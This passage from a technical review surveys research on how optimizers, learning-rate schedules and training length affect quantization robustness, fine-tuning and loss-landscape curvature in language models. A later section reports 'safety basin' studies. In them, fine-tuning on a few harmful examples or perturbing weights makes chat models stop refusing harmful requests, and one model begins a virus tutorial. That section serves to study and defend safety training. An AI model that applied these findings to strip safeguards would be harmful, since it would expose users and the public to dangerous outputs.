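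*Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, for models with fewer than 100 million weights, the best learning-rate schedule was the same at 16, 8 and 6 bits for both AdamW and Muon. Muon's models were better at every size.

### A Muon model that quantized well

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a much more favourable result for Muon in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained two models with 1.4 billion weights on one trillion tokens, one with Adam and one with a recipe built around Muon. After they rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, the Muon model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks and the Adam model averaged 26.5, close to what guessing would score.

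The recipe has three parts, all meant to stop a few activation channels from growing much larger than the rest. The first is the Muon optimizer. Adam scales each weight separately, so its updates depend on which axes describe the activations, and some axes can come to dominate. Muon's updates rotate with the axes, so they don't depend on that choice. The second part makes all channels in a normalization layer share one scaling factor, instead of each having its own learned factor. Adam still trains the embeddings, so the third part adds a learned matrix next to them to spread any outliers over many channels. After training, one can merge this matrix into the embeddings.

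Shorter runs on 100 billion tokens show what each part contributed. The last column adds a Hadamard transform inside the feed-forward layers.

| Training recipe | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | 4-bit, Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Muon, shared norm factor | 67 | 41.8 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Muon, embedding matrix | 703 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
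| Muon, both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

Switching from Adam to Muon raised the 4-bit score by only 2.2 points, and the two architectural changes added another 8.5. Muon alone did not prevent outliers, and *S2D* (2026) also reports large activation outliers under both AdamW and Muon in SigLIP-2, a model that handles images and text. Park and colleagues did not publish a run that combined Adam with the new architecture, so it isn't clear how much of the full recipe's success depends on Muon.

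Kurtosis tracked the 4-bit scores better here than in Vlassis and colleagues' tests, but not perfectly. When Park and colleagues also used Muon for the embeddings, kurtosis fell from 1,575 to 361, yet the 4-bit score fell too, from 29.0 to 26.3.

The two teams disagree about Adam and Muon even without the architectural changes. The Adam and Muon models that Park and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens had the same benchmark score and the same perplexity on Wikipedia text (11.4) before quantization. In a milder test with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, where less of the rounding falls on the activations, perplexity rose to 21.6 for Adam but only 13.8 for Muon.

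Much of the disagreement concerns Adam. When both weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits, Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW model kept most of its accuracy, while Park and colleagues' Adam model did no better than guessing. So Adam doesn't always produce models that quantize badly. The difference may come from architecture or training length, but no experiment separates the two. Vlassis and colleagues used OLMo2, which normalizes the queries and keys in its attention layers and places its normalization layers differently from the LLaMA design that Park and colleagues used. Vlassis and colleagues trained for 20 tokens per weight, compared with about 70 in Park and colleagues' short runs and 700 in their long ones.

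The difference between Adam and the full Muon recipe also depends on the quantizer. After plain 4-bit rounding, the models trained on a trillion tokens had a perplexity of 14,476 with Adam and 46 with the Muon recipe. With SpinQuant, which learns rotations that make a model easier to round, the perplexities were 14.9 and 13.7.

### Later comparisons of Adam and Muon

In the closest test from 2026, Geetika and colleagues rounded only the weights. They started from the released GPT-2 small and a released 70-million-weight Pythia model, trained them further on web text with several optimizers, and quantized the results to 4 bits with AWQ, which chooses scales for blocks of 128 weights using sample text. The table gives perplexity before and after quantization, averaged over three training seeds.

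| Optimizer | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | Rise | Pythia before | Pythia after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 22.96 | 23.87 | 3.98% | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| AdamW | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.55% | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% |
| SGD | 24.17 | 25.25 | 4.46% | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% |

Muon and AdamW were nearly equal, with neither consistently more robust. SGD did worst on both models, but the SGD-trained versions were also worse before quantization, because the test did not compare models at equal loss. Every optimizer started from the same weights and trained for only about 400 million more tokens, so the results are weak evidence about models trained with one optimizer from the beginning. They do show that Muon training need not lead to a collapse when only the weights are quantized and the quantizer uses small blocks.

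*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and finds that the Muon models withstood quantization better. The two optimizers produced almost identical distributions of weight values, so the paper attributes the difference to the activations. The kurtosis of the activations again predicted robustness imperfectly, since on one benchmark Muon was more robust despite slightly higher kurtosis.

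None of these tests repeats the comparison of six optimizers at matched loss, and that comparison's fixed budget of 20 training tokens per weight is a serious limitation. In the noise tests by Li and colleagues, AdamW's advantage over Muon grew with more training tokens per weight. If quantization follows the same pattern, Muon would fall further behind after long pretraining. But the trillion-token model of Park and colleagues shows that a Muon model can still quantize well after such training if its architecture suppresses outliers.

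## Learning-rate decay and training length in released models

Most released models train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 3,000 per weight. Later checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) often withstand weight changes less well than earlier ones. Researchers disagree about whether the extra data or the falling learning rate causes this.

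### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint to get the best result on the new task. Before fine-tuning, performance rose steadily with training length. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of models pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for this effect, where pretraining beyond some number of tokens makes a model perform worse after a later change.

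The effect depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to handle images, its image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, while its scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell. OLMo-7B showed no catastrophic overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, so it may not have trained long enough to show it.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more data and had a lower learning rate. Springer, Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this confound. To remove it, they trained their own models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise to each weight, scaled to the spread of the random distribution used to initialize it, so models of the same size received the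 same amount of noise regardless of how many tokens they were trained on.

The increase in perplexity from the noise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, which Springer, Goyal and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer training also improves the model before noise is added, so perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose with more training. With stronger noise, the rise began after fewer tokens.

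Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Tuning the rate for each new task sometimes prevented the damage in a model with 30 million weights, by making the steps smaller. Even so, perplexity on the pretraining data eventually got worse for four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task got worse for two.

They also proved that sensitivity grows in a simple network that multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices and must reproduce a third. The third matrix has singular values $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, and training from small weights learns them one at a time, largest first. If every weight then receives noise with standard deviation $\gamma$, learning the $n$-th singular value changes the noisy loss by at least

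$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

The term $-\sigma_n^2$ is the improvement in the ordinary loss, and $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ is the extra loss from noise, which grows because the network's larger weights amplify the noise. With $d = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the two terms sum to $(1 - \sigma_n)\sigma_n$. Learning a singular value of 3 can therefore lower the noisy loss by as much as 6, but learning one of 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. Late in training, only small singular values remain to be learned, so further training raises the noisy loss.

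This proof treats pretraining as gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so it involves no learning-rate decay. It also leaves out the limit of $2/\eta$ that a finite learning rate $\eta$ places on curvature. The theorem therefore shows that long training can increase sensitivity when step size doesn't limit curvature, but not that this happens at a high, constant learning rate.

### Quantization error in six training efforts

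Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts: OLMo, OLMo2, SmolLM3, Apertus, OpenSci and Amber. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and the longest run used 15 trillion tokens. They rounded the weights to 3 or 4 bits with GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate as it rounds. They then measured the percentage rise in validation loss.

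SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, is the most informative case because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 of its 11 trillion training tokens. Quantization error rose quickly at first, then stayed nearly level until the constant phase ended. When the learning rate began to fall, the error jumped well above any earlier value, while the validation loss before rounding improved. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks after 3-bit rounding showed a similar but noisier pattern. By the end of the constant phase, the model had seen over 3,000 tokens per weight, about as many as OLMo-1B, so training on many tokens did not by itself make the model fragile.

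The OpenSci models behaved the same way. In OLMo2, the error grew gradually while the learning rate followed a slow cosine curve, then rose sharply when the learning rate decayed steeply over a short period at the end. Amber and Apertus were less regular. Amber's 4-bit error climbed after a brief spike in the unrounded model's validation loss, and Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the start, possibly for numerical reasons. In both, the error still increased as the learning rate fell.

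Later training stages can undo part of the damage, so fragility doesn't seem to grow steadily with every additional token. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the quantization error, further training on reasoning increased it considerably, and fine-tuning on instructions and preferences reduced it again.

### Small runs with several token budgets

To separate training length from decay, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. At several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, they branched off a copy and lowered its learning rate to zero. All the copies ended with similar quantization error, despite a nearly tenfold range in training data. The error rose slightly during the constant-rate phase.

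They also revisited two studies from 2024 that had attributed quantization damage to the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues had trained models to different token budgets with a cosine schedule and found that quantization did more damage at larger budgets. They found the same in their replication with cosine decay. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, quantization error grew more slowly with the token budget in models with 70 million weights and did not grow in models with 160 million. Ouyang and colleagues had compared checkpoints from different points in training, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the stage of the schedule.

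This criticism applies less directly to the small models of Springer, Goyal and colleagues, each of which completed its decay. But their cosine schedule lengthens with the run. A cosine schedule that ends at zero spends about 20% of training below a tenth of its peak rate, which is 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 26 billion in a run of 128 billion. Longer runs therefore give curvature much more time to rise under a loose limit, even if every run ends at the same learning rate. A linear decay over the last tenth of training spends only 1% of the run at such low rates.

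The two sets of small runs also cover different ranges of tokens per weight. The model with 30 million weights reached about 4,300, while the one with 160 million reached about 625. Training length may matter more at the higher ratio, as the slow growth in the models with 70 million weights suggests. Repeating the longest runs with a constant learning rate and a short decay would settle much of this dispute.

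A higher peak learning rate also reduced quantization error, as it did in the experiments by Watts and colleagues. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw this effect even when comparing models with similar validation loss, and again in an OLMo2 model with 7 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. More weight decay also reduced the error, but by less.

### Averaging weights instead of lowering the learning rate

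With a constant learning rate, gradient noise keeps the weights fluctuating, which raises the loss, so developers lower the rate. Averaging several checkpoints also cancels much of this fluctuation. On a quadratic loss, averaging five checkpoints with independent noise reduces the excess loss to a fifth of a single checkpoint's, about the same effect as cutting a small learning rate to a fifth. On a real loss surface the two methods can differ, because a model that continues training at a low rate can move into a sharper region.

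Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the latest five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, of a 160-million-weight model trained at a constant learning rate. Before quantization, the averaged model had a lower loss than the individual checkpoints but a higher loss than models trained with a decaying learning rate. After 3-bit quantization, the averaged model had a lower loss than all the models trained with decay. Averaging released OLMo-1B checkpoints also improved that model before and after 4-bit quantization.

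Averages of separate runs had the same advantage. OLMo2's developers averaged several final models trained on different mixtures or orders of data, and the result had less 3-bit quantization error than any of the individual models. The released SmolLM3, a weighted average of a preference-tuned model and an earlier checkpoint, was also more robust than either.

### Curvature during the decay

In the runs with 160 million weights, the trace of the Hessian stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the decay, closely following the quantization error. The 25 largest eigenvalues also all rose during the decay, but the largest had already risen once early in the constant phase, while the other eigenvalues stayed low. The trace was therefore a better guide to quantization damage than the largest eigenvalue, which fits the theory for weight changes that resemble random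 noise.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding moved the weights further in models trained at higher peak learning rates, yet raised their loss less, so the distance moved can't explain the smaller damage. The trace and the largest eigenvalue were also lower in these models. This is good evidence that flatness contributes to robustness against quantization, although they did not measure the curvature along each rounding error or test how much of the difference flatness accounts for.

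They also examined the size of the gradient, which grows late in training under AdamW. A modified optimizer called AdamC reduced this growth but left the quantization error almost unchanged, so gradient size is unlikely to explain the jump on its own.

### Fine-tuning models with and without decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test of how learning-rate decay during pretraining affects fine-tuning, in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on the same data, using either a constant learning rate or one of several decaying schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on Tülu-3 instructions at many learning rates and kept the best result. The table shows how the constant-rate model differed from the best decayed model on each measure.

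| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before | Benchmarks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate models were worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards in every row. The gains are small, but the comparison is strict because it uses the best decayed schedule in each column, which could vary between columns. The benchmarks differed before and after fine-tuning, so the results show that these models adapt better but don't measure how much they forget.

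Among models with a billion weights, those trained with learning-rate decay had a Hessian trace two to three times as high as the one trained at a constant rate. Across schedules, models with a higher trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). This correlation adds little to the direct comparison because there were so few models and one schedule was an outlier.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) returned to public checkpoints to explain the original finding. They estimated sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, which both had a long constant learning-rate phase, this estimate stayed level until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. They also fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints on Anthropic-HH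 for the same number of steps, and forgetting increased suddenly at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

Their explanation is that lengthening a fine-tuning step brings smaller and smaller reductions in the fine-tuning loss, while the model's internal activations keep drifting from their original pattern at a roughly constant rate. On a quadratic loss, going halfway to the minimum achieves three quarters of the possible improvement for half the movement. Large steps therefore cause more drift for the same improvement. Decay during pretraining leaves the model sharper, so a step of the same length overshoots more easily, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate during fine-tuning. In line with this, among billion-parameter models that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those fine-tuned at a lower learning rate had forgotten less.

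Other work confirms that long pretraining can cause problems in fine-tuning but doesn't isolate the reason. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that fine-tuned copies of BERT models and OLMo can diverge more after small disturbances if the model was pretrained for longer, whereas longer pretraining made small image networks more stable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) finds that gradually switching from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss reduces the damage from overtraining in OLMo-1B, as does mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The damage thus depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on the pretrained model.

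### The claim that basins widen

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their experiment with a GPT-2 model of 127 million weights, the region in which the model withstood random noise widened as pretraining continued. They suggest that very long training might therefore protect a model from later damage, and they attribute this effect to gradient noise, which tends to favour flat regions.

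Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "wide". Suppose noise of size $s$ gives an early checkpoint a loss of $3.5 + s^2$ and a later one a loss of $3 + 1.5s^2$. The later checkpoint has higher curvature, and noise of any size raises its loss more. But its loss stays below 4 until $s$ reaches 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the early one, so its basin is wider by that measure. The small models of Springer, Goyal and colleagues behaved like this before their turning point, when longer training increased the damage from noise but still lowered the loss of the noisy model. The GPT-2 model was trained on about 160 tokens per weight, near the bottom of the range in that study.

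Benchmark scores can hide growing sensitivity in a similar way. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and noise changes the right answer's lead in score from 1 to −0.1 in an early checkpoint and from 3 to 0.25 in a later one. The loss rises by 0.43 in the early checkpoint and 0.53 in the later one, but only the early one changes its answer. Chen and colleagues find flat-bottomed basins in the benchmark scores of released models, while likelihood changes smoothly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned OLMo-1B and the quantized SmolLM3 lost benchmark accuracy too.

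The scaling of the noise is a less likely cause. Chen and colleagues gave every weight noise of the same size, while Springer, Goyal and colleagues scaled it to the initial weights, but neither increased the noise as the weights grew. The amount of noise could matter more. The GPT-2 tests used noise of up to 0.035 per weight, 3,500 times the size used in the sharpness estimates by Rofin and colleagues. A small sharp well inside a broad flat one would look sharp under the smaller noise and wide under the larger. However, Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that damage grew even faster with training length when the noise was stronger.

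Incomplete decay doesn't explain the GPT-2 result either. A falling learning rate should make later checkpoints sharper, and so make the basin narrower. Most plausibly, the basin widened because the model was improving, but nobody has tested this by measuring both kinds of width on the same checkpoints.

### Separating data, schedule and loss

A later checkpoint usually differs from an earlier one in its data, learning rate and loss. A long constant phase, as in SmolLM3, separates the amount of data from the learning rate, so that run is strong evidence against training length as the main cause of quantization error. It doesn't separate the learning rate from the loss, because the loss drops as the learning rate decays. In OLMo2, the steep decay also coincided with a switch to higher-quality data. Even hundreds of checkpoints don't solve this problem, because checkpoints from the same run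 share the same history.

In the controlled runs, quantization error jumped in the models with 160 million weights even though they were trained on the same collection of text throughout, so the jump doesn't require a change of data. Lower loss doesn't always make a model more fragile either. Averaging checkpoints reduced both the loss and the damage from rounding, and rounding did different amounts of damage to models with similar loss, depending on their peak learning rate.

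Rofin and colleagues tested decay directly and did not find that it raised sharpness. They continued training SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint in its constant phase for 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant in one copy and lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. Sharpness was similar in both copies and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that a change of training data or the short duration was responsible, and say they can't claim that decay causes sharpness. The original decay lasted about a trillion tokens, some 500 times as long as theirs, so their result is weak evidence against the full-length comparisons by Yano and colleagues, in which decay did raise the curvature.

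## Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions in released models

The trace of the Hessian, which rises as the learning rate decays, averages curvature over all directions. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined different kinds of direction separately in released language models. They moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model by increasing distances and recorded benchmark scores along the way. Because they used each model as its developers had trained it, their results can test whether flatness explains robustness but not whether the optimizer affects it.

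When the weights moved in random directions, scores stayed about the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed, although coding scores slipped earlier. In worst-case directions, which do as much damage as possible, scores collapsed almost at once. Results for fine-tuning directions fell between these two, and how far a model could move along them depended on the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues describe the region before the collapse in random directions as a "basic capability" basin that pretraining creates. Fine-tuning then creates smaller basins inside it for abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety.

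Testing a few random directions isn't enough to show that nearly all directions are alike, so Chen and colleagues used a Clopper–Pearson test, which bounds an unknown proportion from a finite sample. If a share $q$ of all random directions were damaging, $n$ independent draws would all miss them with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the upper bound at 95% confidence. With 100 draws and no failures, that bound is just under 3%. But the test only covers directions that random sampling is likely to produce, and these barely overlap with the few steep ones.

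The second-order expansion shows how the same model can be so wide in one sense and so narrow in another. Suppose a model can tolerate a fixed rise in loss. With $n$ weights, the distance it can move in a random direction, divided by the distance it can move in the worst one, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,\lambda_{\max}}{\mathrm{tr}\,H}}.$$

If $n$ is 7.6 billion and the trace is 1,000 times the largest eigenvalue, the random edge is about 2,800 times as far away as the worst-case edge. The loss is unlikely to stay quadratic over such distances, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

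The order of training methods can also reverse depending on which kind of width is measured. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with methods that restrict weights or gradients to a low rank. Ordinary pretraining gave models that were sharp along random directions but flat along a direction chosen by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. GaLore, which compresses the gradients, gave models that were sharp along the chosen direction but moderately flat along random ones, so it would have looked better in a test that used only random noise.

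### Right-or-wrong scoring and the flat floor

Likelihood changes smoothly even where benchmark scores stay level, so the flat region in the scores could come partly from right-or-wrong scoring. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and a random move changes this lead by a normally distributed amount whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance moved. When the standard deviation is 1 point, only about one answer in 740 becomes wrong. At three times that distance, about one in six does. The score can therefore seem to drop suddenly even though the model has changed gradually.

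Chen and colleagues define their basin by capability. Models inside it perform nearly identically, and models outside it lose all their abilities. A smooth change in likelihood is compatible with this definition. The definition is reasonable for a user who only needs the same answers as before, but it doesn't show that the loss is flat.

Right-or-wrong scoring also doesn't always produce a flat region around the original weights. If many correct answers scored only slightly above the alternatives, accuracy would start falling as soon as the weights changed. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy changed gradually along a random direction, and in two subjects it was highest slightly away from the original weights. This was one model and one direction, but it suggests that accuracy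 stays flat only if correct answers also lead by a wide enough margin, which depends on the weights.

Long answers need larger leads than short ones. If each token has a one in 740 chance of changing, a program that needs 200 particular tokens fails about 24% of the time. This may be why coding scores fell early, though real programs can often still work after a token changes.

Evolution strategies give another reason to doubt that the loss is perfectly flat around a trained model. These gradient-free optimizers score many noisy copies of a model and move its weights towards the better ones, so they would have nothing to learn from if every copy scored exactly the same. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found cases in which every noisy copy did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving during training. *Recoverable but Not Stationary*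 (2026) also finds that random search around a language model can identify directions that improve performance on a task, although this depends strongly on the task and the size of the noise.

### What the smoothing guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that tolerance to random noise limits the damage from any weight change, including the worst one. They use randomized smoothing, a technique best known for protecting classifiers against altered inputs. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's score, between 0 and 1, and let $g(\theta)$ be its average score after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Then for any weight change $\delta$,

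$$g(\theta+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(g(\theta)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

In the proof, the worst case is the score function whose noised average falls fastest as the weights move by $\delta$, among all those with the same starting average. This function equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and 0 on the other. If the noised score is 0.9, the boundary must lie $1.28\sigma$ from the current weights, because a normal variable stays below 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time. Moving the weights towards the boundary shortens this distance and lowers the noised score.

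The table shows what this guarantees when $\sigma = 0.003$ and the noised score starts at 0.9.

| Total distance moved | Guaranteed noised score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.005 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

These distances are for the whole weight vector, not for each weight. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 260. A model that withstands this noise won't necessarily withstand every change of the same length, because the noise is spread over billions of directions and its component along any one of them is typically only 0.003. The guarantee depends on that component, so the distance it covers doesn't grow with the size of the model.

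Real fine-tuning moves weights far beyond the distance at which the guarantee is useful. Chen and colleagues compare fine-tuning distances with a basin size of 250.99, the length of noise of $\sigma = 0.003$ on each of 7 billion weights. One model that DeepSeek produced by distillation had moved 358.99, or about 120,000 times $\sigma$. Even the first step of full fine-tuning with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.00001, moves 7.6 billion weights by a total of about 0.87, and the guaranteed score is already effectively zero at that distance.

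The paper gives the noise size as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places, but the choice hardly matters here. A guaranteed score of 0.5 would extend to a distance of 0.038 with noise of 0.03, compared with 0.0038 with noise of 0.003. To extend it to a distance of 250.99, the model would have to keep its score of 0.9 under noise of about 196 per weight. In the GPT-2 experiments, noise of 0.03 was enough to double the loss of the AdamW model. Training with Gaussian noise can enlarge the guarantee by raising the tolerable $\sigma$, but not by nearly enough.

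The inequality also applies to $g$, the average over noised copies, whereas developers normally release the fine-tuned weights without noise. In principle, $f$ could be zero at exactly those weights and high all around them. That seems unlikely for an ordinary update, but a worst-case guarantee should rule out even unlikely cases.

The random edge is also a poor practical limit on fine-tuning. DeepSeek's distilled model lies 43% beyond it and still works, while a much shorter move in a worst-case direction destroys a model's abilities.

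### Safety basins

Peng and colleagues had already found in 2024 that four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights kept refusing harmful requests within some distance of their original weights, but abruptly stopped beyond it. They named the region where a model still refuses the "safety basin". To measure it, they added random changes to the weights, scaling each layer's change to that layer's norm, and counted refusals of 80 harmful requests by looking for typical phrases. The basin had a similar shape when another language model judged the answers.

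A model could still write fluently outside the basin. LLaMA2-7B-chat became incoherent only when the change exceeded about 40% of the weights' norm. It began a tutorial on creating computer viruses after a 25% change in one direction, but refused after a 25% change in the opposite direction. A basin can therefore extend farther from the original weights in one direction than in the opposite one.

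Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly moved the models out of the safety basin. After training on ten such examples, LLaMA2-7B-chat complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. Training on 100 raised compliance to 95.4%, but when Peng and colleagues mixed in 100 safe examples, compliance was 0.2%. The mixed run used twice as many examples and made twice as many passes over them, so less training doesn't explain the result. They conclude that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning stays within the safety basin, which is true by definition if the basin is the region where the model is safe.

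The width of the basin before fine-tuning may predict how much damage fine-tuning does. Peng and colleagues measure the basin with a score called VISAGE, the average share of harmful requests that the model doesn't comply with under random weight changes of up to half the weights' norm. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. LLaMA2 was also safer after harmful fine-tuning, but only by 1.3 to 4 percentage points on the 520 requests, and two models are too few to establish a relationship.

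Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *AsFT* (2026, first released in June 2025) that the basin's width depends strongly on direction. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to get an "alignment direction", and compared it with the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. The table gives the largest relative change each model tolerated before it became unsafe.

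| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The table supports the narrow claim that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in unusually sensitive directions. Yang and colleagues go too far when they attribute the danger to movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found random directions to be relatively safe.

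They also tested a penalty on the part of each update perpendicular to the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a news classification task. The penalty reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy on the classification task at 84.3%. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction did not help. The direction of an update therefore seems to matter in training as well as in maps of the surface, although the perpendicular penalty may also have made the updates shorter.

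Sensitive directions can persist through fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses gradients to choose two directions in LLaMA-3 8B and finds that the loss rises steeply at similar positions before and after LoRA fine-tuning.

The measured size of a safety basin depends on both the model's weights and its prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's request, one Mistral model's VISAGE score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 with no change to its weights. Comparisons between models therefore need to control the prompt as well as the size and direction of the weight change.

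Fine-tuning data can also change the basin, even when the optimizer stays the same. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on different selections of 3,000 harmless instructions, using AdamW and identical settings. The original Qwen-2.5-7B chat model had a VISAGE score of 78.5. The score fell to 65.5 after training on examples with moderate gradients, 57.0 after training on a random selection, and 48.8 after training on examples with the largest gradients. The three selections ranked in the same order for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

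VISAGE depends on both the width of a basin and the safety of the unperturbed model at its centre. After training on the largest-gradient examples, the unperturbed Qwen model complied with 18.4% of harmful requests, up from 2.1%. This 16-point loss of safety could account for about half of the 30-point fall in VISAGE, so the fall may overstate how much the basin narrowed.

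## Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer or a different one

The fine-tuning optimizer, like the data, affects how the weights change. In 2025, the developers of Moonlight, a language model pretrained with Muon, reported that fine-tuning worked less well when the optimizer differed from the one used in pretraining. In each of two studies from May 2026, researchers examined this mismatch by pretraining one model with Adam or AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuning each model separately with each optimizer.

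### Forgetting in two GPT-2 models

Liu and colleagues pretrained their GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned each model on mathematics problems (MetaMathQA), instructions (Alpaca) and code (Magicoder), using four or five learning rates per optimizer. They evaluated checkpoints throughout each run to plot the tradeoff between learning and forgetting for each combination of model and optimizer.

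On all three tasks, the models pretrained with AdamW and Muon each forgot less at the same loss on the new task when fine-tuned with their pretraining optimizer. SGD, which wasn't used to pretrain either model, learned the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

The ranking of AdamW and Muon reversed, so neither is simply the better optimizer for fine-tuning. The difference in quality between the two pretrained models doesn't explain the result either, since both optimizers start from the same weights in each comparison. The main weakness is scale, as the experiment used only one pretraining run per optimizer, with about 123 million weights.

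### Why a matching update may do less damage

Liu and colleagues explain the result one layer at a time. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, so an update $\Delta W$ changes its output by $\Delta W x$. They approximate the layer's Hessian with products of gradients, each of which is a column vector times $x^\top$, and keep only the part that depends on $x$. Forgetting in that layer is then proportional to

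$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|_2^2,$$

averaged over the inputs that pretraining text produces. An update does little damage if it hardly changes the layer's response to those inputs.

The inequality from their account of activation sparsity limits this change in response: $\|\Delta W x\|_\beta$ is at most $\|\Delta W\|_{\alpha,\beta}\,\|x\|_\alpha$.

An optimizer derived from the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\alpha,\beta}$ gets a given first-order reduction in the new task's loss with the smallest possible $\|\Delta W\|_{\alpha,\beta}$. If the pretraining optimizer had the same $\alpha$, then according to Liu and colleagues it also kept $\|x\|_\alpha$ small. Keeping both norms small limits forgetting. They prove that matching $\alpha$ keeps forgetting within a constant factor of the least possible for a given amount of learning. Sign descent and Lion should therefore also suit a model pretrained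 with AdamW, though Liu and colleagues did not test either in fine-tuning.

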